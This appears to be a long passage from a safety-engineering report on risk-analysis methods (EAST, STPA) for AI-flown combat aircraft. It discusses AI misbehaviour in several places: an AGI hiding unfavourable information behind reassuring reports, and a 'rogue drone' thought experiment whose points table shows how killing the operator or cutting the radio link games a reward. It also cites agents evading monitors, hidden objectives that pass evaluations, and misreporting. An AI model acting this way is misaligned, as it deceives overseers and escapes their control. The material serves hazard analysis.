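The premise that accidents result from failures of communication is too broad as a theory of accidents. Stanton and Harvey also apply it to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, in which a train driver passed a red signal. Communication failed there only in the sense that the driver did not act on the signal, and almost any mistake is a failure of communication in that sense. The premise doesn't have to explain every accident to be used in searching for risks, but analysts need another method for cases in which everyone has the right information and pursues the wrong goal. This is a good reason to use broken links together with broken nodes, as Salmon and colleagues did for an AGI-based combat aircraft in 2024.

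### The Hawk and the frigate

In May 1982, during the Falklands War, an air-launched Exocet missile hit the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield*. The crew detected it too late to react, and 20 of them died. *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* (Stanton, 2023) gives this attack as background to training in which Hawk jets simulate missiles by flying low over the sea towards Royal Navy ships, so that gunners and radar operators can practise responding.

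The Hawk has no radar altimeter to measure its height above the surface accurately, so its pilots judged their height by the waves. In 2000 a Hawk hit the sea, without loss of life, and the Navy raised the minimum height. Civilian pilots with long experience of fast military jets had usually flown these missions. After the government retired the Harrier jet in 2010, the Navy moved less experienced pilots to the Hawk, and then raised the minimum height again.

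Stanton and Harvey built their networks from official documents and two interviews with one expert, who also commented on drafts.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Some of the nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 7 agents | 19 | Pilot, frigate, regulator, sea |
| Task | 10 tasks | 12 | Issuing the risk document, flying the aircraft, Navy training |
| Information | 25 items | 50 | Altitude, near misses, the absence of a radar altimeter |

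*Identifying the risks of human-AI teams in future AGI-based uncrewed combat aircraft* breaks the 31 social and task links one at a time. For each item of information that should pass along a link, it examines what would happen if the item didn't, and then proposes a remedy. It leaves the information network intact on the grounds that information fails only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on or use it. This method identifies 137 risks.

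One of the broken links runs from the pilot to the duty holder, the named person who is accountable for the risk to life in this flying. Britain introduced duty holders after an explosion on a Nimrod patrol aircraft killed 14 people in 2006. If a pilot comes within a few metres of the water and doesn't report it, the duty holder doesn't learn of the near miss. The paper's entry covers only this, but the duty holder may then take flights that were nearly fatal as evidence that the minimum height is safe. The expert said pilots vary in what they report because they disagree about what counts as a near miss. This link is probably already broken some of the time.

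In the task network, issuing the risk document should lead to a revision of the safe flying altitude. If the document does not make anyone responsible for the revision, everyone can read and agree with it while the aircraft keep flying at the old altitude.

A third link, between flying the aircraft and Navy training, includes altitude. If the Hawk flies higher than a missile would, it appears on the frigate's radar sooner. The crew then practise a response they would not have time to carry out in a real attack.

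As with MILTON, the number of risks depends partly on how finely the analysts divided the information. For example, six of the 137 risks describe much the same failure, in which the risk document does not change the flying altitude. There are separate rows for the document, the risk, its likelihood, its severity, safety and responsibility.

The proposed remedies are weak because most of them require somebody to report, define or use the missing information, which is hardly better than telling pilots to be careful. An assessor should ask why the link would break. For example, if pilots disagree about near misses, an instrument that recorded the lowest height of every flight would help more than another instruction to report them.

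### Finding the key nodes

Stanton and Harvey used sociometric status to find the nodes with the most influence over the rest of a network:

sociometric status = (links in + links out) ÷ number of other nodes

The main flying task has three links in and two links out, and there are nine other tasks, so its status is (3 + 2) ÷ 9, or 0.56. The pilot has six links in and two links out, and there are six other agents, so the pilot's status is (6 + 2) ÷ 6, or 1.33. Status can exceed 1 because two agents may be linked in both directions.

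A node is "key" if its status is higher than the network's mean plus one standard deviation. The 12 task links have 24 ends, so the mean status of the ten tasks is 24 ÷ 10 ÷ 9, or 0.27. Only flying the aircraft and issuing the risk document exceeded the threshold, each with a status of 0.44. The flying task also had the highest betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. If it failed, many other tasks would lose their connection with each other.

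These measures count connections, not danger. The sea sends information to four agents and receives none, so its status is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, below the social network's mean of 0.90. But in the accident in 2000, a Hawk hit the sea. The threshold is also only a convention. In a model of road transport, Banks and colleagues marked drivers, whose status was 0.67, as key agents, but drivers would not qualify under Stanton and Harvey's rule. Status can help an assessor decide where to start, but it does not justify leaving the remaining links unbroken.

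### How risk moved from the jet to the ship

The higher minimum height made the Hawk's pilots safer, but it left the frigate's crew less prepared for a real missile. An assessor who looked only at the aircraft would have missed the added risk to the crew. The pilots faced their risk on every training flight, whereas the sailors would face theirs only if someone fired at them, perhaps years later.

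This was easy to miss because responsibility was divided. Each duty holder is accountable for risks within a defined area, and the military aviation regulator has no direct control over how the Navy operates its ships. Everyone responsible for the Hawk could therefore do their job properly and still leave the fleet worse off.

Stanton and Harvey count this among the method's discoveries, but their background description of the case already gives poorer training as a possible consequence of the higher limit. It is also hard to identify any information that failed to arrive, since the Hawk was flying at the height its pilot intended. The analysis did put the pilots' safety and the sailors' training in the same table, where people responsible for one would come across the other.

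Risk could move in the same way with CCAs. Suppose an air force loses several to ground fire and orders the rest to stay ten kilometres further from suspected launchers. It loses fewer aircraft, but their pictures get worse, and the fighter pilot becomes more likely to approve an attack on a lorry. An assessment of the CCA alone would show less risk, even though people in the valley would be in more danger. For every risk control, the assessor needs to ask who was relying on what it changes.

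### An AI-run aircraft in place of the pilot

The following table redraws four of the pilot's links for an aircraft that AI flies, with a human supervisor on the ground and a company that supplies the software. It is an illustration and not part of the Hawk study.

| With a pilot | With an AI-run aircraft |
|---|---|
| Sea → pilot: height, judged by eye | Sea → aircraft: height, from a radar altimeter |
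| Duty holder → pilot: limits and procedures | Duty holder → supervisor: limits and procedures |
| | Supervisor → aircraft: minimum height, orders to turn away |
| Pilot → duty holder: near misses | Aircraft → supervisor: height, plans, recorded near misses |
| | Supervisor → duty holder: near misses |
| Frigate's crew → pilot: feedback and warnings | Frigate's crew → supervisor: feedback and warnings |
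| No equivalent | Supplier → aircraft: software updates |
| No equivalent | Aircraft → supplier: flight data |
| No equivalent | Supplier → duty holder: what each update changes |

There are now nine links instead of four. The link from the sea is better than before, although an altimeter would help the pilot of an ordinary Hawk just as much.

Reports of near misses now have to pass along two links, and the first depends on how a near miss is defined. A frightened pilot knows that something went wrong, but software records a near miss only if the flight meets conditions that the software's designers chose. If they set the limit at five metres, the duty holder will never hear about a flight that missed by six metres.

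The supplier is a new source of risk. Suppose an update makes the aircraft treat the minimum height as an average, so it dips below the limit for a second or two at a time. The supervisor hears about updates only from the duty holder. If the supplier doesn't tell the duty holder about this one, the supervisor may mistake the first dip for a fault and intervene when the aircraft is closest to the water.

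The supervisor and the aircraft each have five links, and there are five other agents for each, so both have a status of 1.0. The mean status is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the threshold for a key agent is 0.93, and both exceed it. A person is still at the centre of the network but now depends on the aircraft for most information about the flight.

Banks and colleagues found a similar pattern when they redrew their road network with connected, automated vehicles. The vehicles' status doubled from 0.83 to 1.67, but the drivers' status also rose, from 0.67 to 1.00. The paper reports that the number of links grew only from 43 to 45, which must be a mistake, because its status scores and density figure both imply 57. In a related study of automated driving, Banks and Stanton used broken links to show that a driver who turns briefly to another task can dramatically change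 the system's structure. Someone supervising several aircraft would constantly be turning to other tasks.

Removing the pilot could move the risk again. With nobody on board to protect, the duty holder might let the aircraft fly much lower. This would give the frigate's crew realistic practice, but a jet would be flying straight at them with no pilot on board to turn it away if the software failed.

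### Links that fail together, and links nobody drew

Stanton and Harvey broke one link at a time and left combinations for future work, but real accidents usually involve several failures. Stanton describes an EAST analysis of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself with a human monitoring it. The analysts judged that 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 agents and 8 of 26 items of information had failed.

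Checking every combination by hand is impractical. The 31 links in the Hawk study make 465 pairs and 4,495 sets of three. But some links would fail together because they depend on the same thing. In the illustration, jamming the radio would cut both links between the supervisor and the aircraft. An assessor can group links that share a radio, a display or a tired person, and break each group at once. An enemy would look for the same groups. *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach* (Lane, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) studied an illegal online market and concluded that EAST can reveal weak points that someone might target.

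The reliance on one expert is harder to fix. Stanton and Harvey had no recordings of people communicating, so they could not show how often anyone used a link. The expert who agreed that the networks were reasonable was also the main source for them, so this agreement is a weak check.

Analysts can break only the links they have drawn, so the method can't identify all the risks in a system. Stanton and Harvey describe it as a way to do so, although they accept that nobody can know whether such a network is complete. The illustration has no link from the supplier to the supervisor, and this gap could do more harm than a break in any of the nine links. An assessor can search for gaps by asking, for each link not drawn, whether one agent would ever need something from the other. Six agents could have 30 links, so there are 21 to consider.

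Ordinary EAST also treats every link as permanently available. *Analysing dynamic work systems using DynEAST* (2022) proposes a separate network for each communication, in chronological order. One night of railway maintenance in Australia needed 40 networks. The extra work may be worthwhile where seconds matter. In the illustration, a warning from the frigate has to reach the supervisor and then the aircraft. If each step takes four seconds and the aircraft is flying at 200 metres a second, it travels 1.6 kilometres before it begins to turn.

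### Information that arrives but is false

In the Patriot shootdowns, the software gave the operators wrong information. A method that only removes information would not find this failure, and Stanton lists wrong information among the extensions that the broken-links method may need. Analysts could include it by asking what happens if each item on each link is missing, late or false. These three questions would have required at least 411 answers in the Hawk study instead of 137.

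If the aircraft's height disappears from the display, the supervisor can see that something is wrong and order a climb. But if the display shows 30 metres when the aircraft is at 10, the supervisor has no reason to act.

McLean and colleagues considered the possibility that an AGI might withhold information that made its own performance look bad. Such an AGI might also send a reassuring report in place of the missing one, so its controllers wouldn't notice that anything was missing. The assessor should therefore record, for every important item of information, whether the recipient can check it independently. In the illustration, the supervisor's best check on the aircraft's reported height is the frigate's crew, who can see the aircraft. If the supervisor hears from them only through a feedback form after the exercise, that check comes too late to prevent a collision.

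## Looking for unsafe commands and misunderstood exchanges

An order can reach the right aircraft intact and still cause an accident. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes a planned test by a pilot in a group of Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. The pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, and the software had a rule, which apparently nobody knew about, to substitute a missile in a better position. The software fired a live missile, even though nothing on the aircraft had broken.

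Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands in advance. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT from the idea that safety depends on control. People and software give commands to other people, software and machines, and get information back about the results. Accidents can happen when a command doesn't suit the circumstances, even if every part works as its designers intended. An analyst using STPA starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could lead to it, whereas breaking nodes starts with a function and breaking links starts with a piece of information.

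### From losses to commands

McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, describe how the four steps were applied to a real aircraft, a remotely piloted model 8.5 times smaller than an Airbus A320. The team first named the losses it wanted to prevent: injury to people, damage to the aircraft, damage to infrastructure, and loss of the mission or its data. It then listed the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as fire or loss of controlled flight. It began with five hazards and later added two, including a failure to collect data.

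In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team began with the engineers' block diagram and assumed that a box called the "Datalink Management Unit" gave commands. The designers explained that it was an Ethernet switch, which only passes commands on. Several other beliefs about how the aircraft worked also proved wrong, and the team counted correcting them among the main benefits of the exercise.

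For each command, analysts then ask when it would be dangerous not to give it, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or out of order, and to stop it too soon or hold it too long. The team checked 33 commands and found 73 unsafe uses. For example, an operator who raises the flaps while flying slowly could lose control of the aircraft.

The last step is to find out why someone would give an unsafe command. An operator might raise the flaps because they think the aircraft is flying faster than it is. They might make this mistake because the display shows the wrong airspeed or doesn't mark the stall speed. The team's remedies included checking the airspeed on a second display and saying each command aloud before giving it.

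STPA analysts usually leave out probabilities. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that this stopped people from dismissing a mistake as one no operator would ever make, and got them to ask when an operator might make it. Leaving out probabilities also suits an aircraft that has never flown. The drawback is that the team ends up with 73 entries and no obvious order for handling them, although it can start with those that could kill someone.

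### An order to break off

Suppose a fighter pilot has permitted a CCA to attack the missile launcher in the valley, but can still order it to break off and return to the fighter's side. The losses to prevent are the deaths of friendly troops or civilians, the loss of an aircraft, and an attack on the transports. In the control structure, a commander on the ground gives orders to the pilot, who gives orders to the CCA's mission software, which controls the engine, wings and weapons. The software reports the CCA's position, fuel, weapons and next intended action to the pilot.

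| Test | When the pilot's use of the order would be unsafe | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Friendly troops have reached the launcher | The CCA attacks them |
| Given when it should not be | The launcher is about to fire and no other aircraft can reach it in time | The launcher hits a transport |
| Mistimed or out of order | The pilot recalls the CCA before moving a second CCA out of its way | The two collide |
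| Stopped too soon | The pilot cancels the order while the troops are still there | The CCA resumes its attack |
| Held too long | The pilot forgets to cancel the order | The CCA ignores a second launcher |

An order that arrives after the missile has been launched has the same effect as no order. McCafferty and Bumgardner's team classified a similar case, lowering the landing gear too late, as "not given".

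The last two rows depend on how the order works. *Unsafe Communication*, an online appendix on STPA, notes that the test of duration applies only to continuous commands. If "break off" is a single message, it has no duration and neither row applies. If it puts the CCA into a state that lasts until the pilot cancels it, both rows apply. The designers then have to decide whether the earlier permission to attack has ended or is only suspended, since a pilot could easily assume the wrong one.

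The analyst looks for causes, beginning with the first row. The pilot may not have heard about the troops, a cause that a broken-links analysis would also reveal. Or the pilot may know about the troops but believe that the permission to attack has already lapsed. Analysts call a controller's picture of what it controls its "process model", and software has one too. The pilot may also have an accurate process model but follow a bad rule, such as waiting for a second report before cancelling any attack.

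Two controllers can together cause an accident even when each has a reasonable understanding of the situation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft coming in to land with little fuel. Its software estimates the crosswind from how much the aircraft slips sideways higher up, calculates that the wind is too strong and abandons the landing. The remote operator could force it to land, but has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and no sign that the software's estimate is different. When the operator asks the aircraft to land again, it abandons the second attempt for the same reason and uses up more fuel.

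The analyst also has to explain how a correct order to break off could fail. An enemy might jam the radio, or the software might mistake the order for a fake sent by the enemy. An AGI-based aircraft might understand the order but infer that the commander would rather have the launcher destroyed. The pilot would see the CCA turn the wrong way and have to guess why.

A War on the Rocks article on such aircraft points out that aircrews have traditionally treated surprises as malfunctions, but software that plans its own actions can behave unexpectedly and still be correct. It recommends that operators judge each surprise on its merits. That is sensible if the CCA unexpectedly flies around a storm, but after an order to break off, the pilot may have only a few seconds in which a second order would help, so the display should show immediately whether the CCA has accepted the first one.

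*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same approach to look for ways people could lose control of AI systems, from an AI quickly copying itself elsewhere to a gradual loss of human influence. The order to break off may be one of the first things to examine, because the pilot relies partly on reports from the aircraft when deciding whether to stop it.

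### When two people can give the same order

In standard STPA, the analyst tests one controller's commands one at a time. This works less well if the ground commander can also order the CCA to attack or break off. When the troops reach the launcher, the pilot may rely on the commander, who has better information about troops, to call off the attack, while the commander relies on the pilot, who is closer to the CCA. Either omission would be harmless if the other person gave the order.

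*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes a method in which analysts test combinations of commands. The pilot and the commander can each give or withhold an order to attack and an order to break off, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. With troops at the launcher, it is unsafe if neither person orders the CCA to break off. It is also unsafe if the pilot orders an attack and the commander orders the CCA to break off, because it might obey whichever message arrives last. If both order it to break off, the CCA can probably return safely, unless they give it different routes.

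The analyst then compares when each person's commands start and end, which gives eight more cases for two people and two commands. Suppose the pilot is handing the CCA over to the commander. If the pilot's control ends before the commander's begins, nobody can recall the aircraft in between. If the commander's control begins before the pilot's ends, both can give the aircraft orders, which is safe only if everyone knows whose orders take priority and the CCA's software follows the same rule.

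The number of combinations grows quickly. Three people with four commands would have 4,096. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, presents an algorithm that handles this by working at a more abstract level and automates part of the search. For example, an analyst might first ask whether anyone orders the CCA to break off, and ask who gives the order only if it matters.

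Kopeikin calls the full method STPA-Teaming. Analysts using it consider nine features of teamwork when looking for causes. Team members may coordinate directly, help complete each other's control loops, need a consistent understanding of the situation, share authority, or transfer it. The other four features are changes during the mission in who has authority over what, who ranks above whom, who belongs to the team, and who can communicate with whom. In the launcher example, an analyst who considered whether the team had a consistent understanding might find that the commander's map showed the troops and the pilot's did not, but each thought the other was seeing the same thing.

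Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method, since almost any second analysis of a system will find something new. A fairer test would have separate teams analyse the same system with different methods.

It is easier to show that some extension is needed. Kopeikin and colleagues examined 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems and found that systems not yet in service had more of the nine features than those already in use. They caution that the sample doesn't represent all systems. Even so, an assessor of a future combat aircraft should expect more shared and shifting authority than today's aircraft have.

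### What the analyses have found

The US Air Force has been experimenting with STPA in testing for about a decade. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) added guidance on human controllers and applied the method to an Air Force product test. In July 2023, the Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, controlled by neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. Before the flight, the test team spent eleven days on STPA over three sessions. Because the networks' behaviour was hard to explain, the team assumed the networks could do anything at any time and asked whether the safety measures around them would be enough.

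Bowers and Thomas report that the measures were effective but had gaps. Software limited each of the networks' commands separately, so two commands that were each within limits could still be dangerous together. It also did not track earlier commands, so the networks could make the aircraft swing further and further from side to side without exceeding a limit. Another mechanism switched the networks off if the aircraft flew too fast or too low, but testers could not easily change its settings, so they could only test it by flying to the real limits.

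The third gap was that the remote pilot had no direct sign of what the networks were doing. The display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but this didn't always mean that the networks were flying the aircraft. McCafferty and Bumgardner found nearly the same fault in their model airliner, where an indicator showed that the automatic control system was healthy and ready to take over but not whether it had done so. Finding such similar faults in two unrelated aircraft suggests that every CCA should be checked for them. Because the XQ-58A's design was already fixed, its test team could only apply what it called "band-aids" to some problems, and it recommended using STPA during design.

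*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis that started before the system existed. In the proposed test, a neural network would bring a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft, while separate software prevented collisions. Before examining any commands, the researchers collected 14 common causes of trouble. In one, the wingman manoeuvres in a way the lead pilot doesn't expect. In another, it forces the lead pilot to change course, which could also happen when a CCA obeys an order to return.

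Their assumptions suit a flight test better than a war. They assumed that a safety pilot would sit in the wingman, that there would be no enemy, that the lead aircraft would fly planned manoeuvres, and that someone would notice any conditions outside the plan. Pilots who supervise automation often miss such conditions, so anyone who uses this list for a CCA has to drop the last assumption and look for causes again.

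*A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (Pennington, 2024) examines teamwork in the air directly, applying a different extension, STPA-Coord, to an uncrewed wingman meant for air combat. The analysis produced 290 accident scenarios and causes, and 83 design suggestions. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that building the model took 54 hours, and stresses that coordination is more than communication. For example, a pilot and a commander can receive all of each other's messages without having settled who decides.

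In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied STPA-Coord to a five-day course in which operators managed up to three drones. One operator assigned tasks and another handled launches, landings and batteries, and they sometimes swapped roles. The researchers observed that operators occasionally couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, particularly during a swap. Frequent alerts about new detections sometimes overwhelmed them. They were also unsure which sensors the drones would favour and whether a drone would continue its task.

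These problems arose in practice, so they are stronger evidence than scenarios analysts imagined. Stensrud and colleagues also say their analysis improved how operators and drones worked together, but they don't compare performance before and after.

Users disagree about how much time STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that it has taken much less time and money than traditional methods, while the flight testers McCafferty and Bumgardner found that it took significantly more time. Both may be right, because the handbook compares STPA with methods such as fault trees, which can be enormous, and the flight testers compared it with their usual hazard worksheets. They also spent an estimated 10 to 15 hours learning the method. This is little time to spend on an aircraft that may carry live missiles near friendly troops.

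### Pairing the decisions of person and machine

An AI system can send a message to the right person on time, and that person may still be unable to use it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the company Synoptix, concentrates on such exchanges. "Left shifting" means doing the work earlier in a project.

The analyst draws the person and the machine as two linked loops, each with the stages observe, orient, decide and act, and marks every point where one passes something to the other. Receiving always counts as observing. For each exchange, the analyst picks possible failures from a general list, adapts them to the case, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

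The list includes six questions about the information an AI gives a person. The illustrative examples here concern a CCA that labels vehicles in the valley.

| | Question | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | One label in five is wrong |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs have a pattern? | Most of the wrong labels are on lorries carrying pipes |
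| Variability | Does the same input always give a similar output? | The same picture scores 91, then 74 |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input greatly change the output? | A shadow moves and a lorry becomes a launcher |
| Uncertainty | Does the AI allow for doubtful inputs and report its own doubt? | It gives a blurred picture as much weight as a clear one |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | The labels become useless with the first snow |

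Analysts also consider whether the person uses the output as its designers intended. Misuse includes following advice without understanding it, and disuse is ignoring advice that could help. Larwood and colleagues don't define abuse, but Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) applies the term to designers and managers who automate work without proper regard for the consequences. An air force would do this if it gave each pilot eight CCAs because the software could handle eight, without checking whether the pilot could.

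### A landing order nobody can follow

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an imaginary airport, where an AI recommends changes to the landing order to limit delays. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land it sooner.

In the example, an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the AI sends its recommendation to the controller's screen. The AI has then finished its "decide" stage, but the controller is only beginning to observe. The analysts say this exchange could fail if the recommended order keeps changing, takes too long to understand, or is incomprehensible to the controller.

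They trace the incomprehensible recommendation back to its possible causes and forward to its effects. The AI may lack robustness if the traffic is near the limits of what its designers planned for. It may lack stability if small changes in the traffic keep altering the recommended order. For instance, if the AI revises the order every 10 seconds and the controller needs 15 seconds to understand it, each order will be replaced before the controller understands it.

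The controller immediately loses time and gets no benefit from the AI. After this happens several times, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, including good ones, which is disuse. Or the controller may accept the order without understanding it, which is misuse. The same fault could produce opposite behaviour in two controllers, so average acceptance rates might look normal.

Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller when the AI nears the limits of its design, though they admit these limits can be difficult to detect. They also suggest training, and monitoring for unusual patterns in the recommendations that controllers accept. Engineers can reduce instability by making a system ignore small changes. At the airport, the AI might revise the order only if doing so saved at least two minutes. That would give the controller time to read, but the rule would need an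 exception for an aircraft short of fuel.

None of the six questions directly covers the failure in this example. An AI could be accurate, unbiased, consistent, stable and robust, and disclose its uncertainty, but still produce a landing order that takes a minute to understand. Larwood and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, and the obvious question to add is whether the recipient can understand the output in the time available.

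### What each search would miss

Analysts can sometimes find the same problem with either method, working in opposite directions. Kopeikin and colleagues give an example of STPA in which software proposes plans for a fleet of drones and an operator approves one too late, when it no longer suits the mission. They trace the delay to the software, which revises its plans so often that the operator is always reviewing the next one. An analyst using paired loops could start by asking whether the plans were stable and then arrive at the late approval.

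STPA is better than paired loops for finding unsafe commands. If the pilot and the commander give the CCA contradictory orders, an analyst who examines only the exchanges between the pilot and the CCA may miss the conflict. Paired loops also lack a list of losses that an analyst could use to identify which awkward exchanges could kill someone. Larwood and colleagues intend their method to supplement established safety analysis and human factors work.

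Paired loops are better for finding patterns in an AI's mistakes and changes in how people respond to those mistakes. The XQ-58A team's assumption that the AI could do anything at any time is a good basis for designing safeguards, but it doesn't help testers choose which mistakes to look for. Suppose a CCA tells the pilot before each of 100 attacks whether the target is still hostile, and is wrong five times. An STPA analyst would record that a wrong message could stop the pilot from ordering the CCA to break off. Asking about bias might reveal that all five errors involved friendly troops in captured enemy vehicles. The messages would then be least reliable when the pilot most needed to break off, and testers would know to include captured vehicles in the next trial.

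## What the assessments of AGI-based combat aircraft found

Paul Salmon, professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Australia, and seven colleagues have studied the risks of an imagined AGI-based combat aircraft. In 2022 they broke the nodes of an abstraction hierarchy and traced the most critical risks to goals pursued at the expense of other values and to an AGI too intelligent for people to manage, rather than to poor performance. Read and colleagues applied three methods in 2023 and reported the same conclusion in almost the same words. In 2024 Salmon and colleagues combined broken nodes with broken links and sorted the results into five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement.

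The team may have expected its main conclusion. McLean, Read and colleagues had already found fears of AGI escaping human control and of AGI with unsafe or badly aligned goals in their 2021 literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. All six later worked on the combat aircraft assessments, so they probably expected goal alignment and super-intelligence risks before they broke any nodes. When McLean and colleagues summarised the review in their MILTON study, they didn't mention over-control or enfeeblement, so those two categories may be better evidence that the methods can find risks the analysts weren't already looking for.

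According to the 2024 study, conventional safety management systems have never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. A safety management system is the set of routines an organisation uses to find and control hazards and check that the controls still work. The team's project page at UniSC, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the danger to AGI's ability to learn, improve and reorganise itself, with computing power beyond human cognition. Safety managers normally rely on equipment staying much as it was when engineers approved it and on someone being able to predict what it will do, and an AGI could undermine both.

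The claim is stronger for super-intelligence than for goal alignment. Safety managers have always had to deal with people who pursue one goal at the expense of others, such as airline executives who press tired crews to leave on time. The new risk is that the equipment might do this too. A manager can interview a pilot who cut corners and learn what pressure they were under, but an AGI's account of its reasons might be unreliable.

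Over-control and enfeeblement are not new in this sense, but Salmon and colleagues think they also need new controls. They expect existing processes to manage most risks in only one category, sub-optimal performance.

### Sub-optimal performance

Sub-optimal performance means the aircraft does its job badly. While searching the valley for the missile launcher, it might mistake a lorry for the launcher or misjudge how much fuel it needs to get home. Armed forces already have design processes for such problems, covering everything from writing requirements to testing, maintenance and upgrades.

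Those processes work only if people use them. In March 2026 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an association with more than 3,000 members, objected to a high-level push for "untested, immature AI" in American defence. Its *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) cites research in which AI agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, took destructive actions and misreported what they had done. On a combat aircraft, obeying unauthorised people could let an enemy give orders, and misreporting could lead a pilot to believe that an attack had ended when it had not.

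The society relies partly on papers from 2021 and 2023 to show that AI cannot yet perform reliably in complex, dangerous settings. AI has improved enormously since then, so that part of the evidence is out of date. The objection to skipping tests doesn't depend on those papers, because even excellent software can have a fault that nobody has looked for.

Existing processes also have trouble with software that keeps changing. Suppose testers show 300 typical contacts to a CCA and it labels all of them correctly. They can be about 95% confident that it would get fewer than 1 in 100 such contacts wrong. A software update might change any of those labels, so they would need to repeat the test. If the supplier issued an update every fortnight, they would have to check 7,800 contacts a year. If the software also learned in flight, the aircraft might no longer match its test results by the time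 it landed.

The 2024 study claims that existing processes can manage most of these risks. They can manage a camera that fails in the cold, but they are less suited to software when testers have to measure its performance again every two weeks. An assessor should list risks like the second separately, even though they are ordinary performance failures.

### Goal alignment and the "rogue drone"

Goal alignment risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of something else that people value. The most famous example involving a combat aircraft is a simulation that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's account, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, a simulated drone earned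 points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack and sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose points, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

Hamilton later told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also told The War Zone that it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". The story is therefore not evidence that any AI has behaved like this, though Hamilton maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

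Imagine 20 missile sites worth 10 points each. The operator forbids attacks on 8 of them, and killing the operator costs 100 points.

| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 12 | 120 |
| Kills the operator | 20 | 200 − 100 = 100 |
| Destroys the tower | 20 | 200 |

With the penalty, the drone earns more by obeying than by killing the operator, but it earns the most by destroying the tower. If the designers penalized that as well, the drone could get the same 200 points by flying behind a hill, where the operator's orders would not reach it.

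The story works only if the drone may attack when it receives no objection, as at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or if it can change its own rules. If it could fire only after the operator approved, killing the operator or cutting the radio link would prevent all further attacks and earn it no points. The War Zone raised much the same problem, and also asked why designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks entirely.

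Requiring approval for each attack would remove the drone's incentive to cut the link, but would create an incentive to obtain more approvals. It could get them by finding better targets or by making doubtful ones look better. An assessor therefore has to determine what earns the software a good score under the actual rules for firing, and whether it could raise that score in a way the designers would reject.

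The drone in the story has a badly chosen measure of success. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, in which an agent exploits a flawed specification, from one in which the agent's own objective has diverged from the intended one and the agent hides it. Such an agent might behave safely while people are evaluating it and pursue a different objective in service. Testers could catch the badly chosen measure by including tempting but forbidden targets in a trial, but they might miss a hidden objective however many of these targets they included.

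### How far office agents resemble flight software

In October 2026, Fortune and ABC News reported on cases, disclosed by OpenAI, in which AI agents had exceeded their limits while pursuing a task, sometimes by weakening the software that monitored them. These agents worked on computers, not aircraft, and how relevant their behaviour is to a combat aircraft depends on which of the aircraft's software is being assessed.

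The word "agent" causes some confusion here because it covers software with very different ranges of action. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an "AI agent" was controlling the flight of a modified F-16 in tests, with a human on the loop. An office agent can read files, write programs, send messages and change settings, so it has many ways around an obstacle. Software that only flies an aircraft can take far fewer actions, and it cannot switch off a monitoring program unless engineers have given it a way to do so.

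Flight software can still exploit a badly designed reward. If engineers train it in a simulator and reward it for staying behind an opponent, it may learn to fly closer than any pilot would consider safe. This is also a goal alignment problem, but engineers can look for it by watching what the aircraft does, and they don't need to worry that the software will write a persuasive message justifying it.

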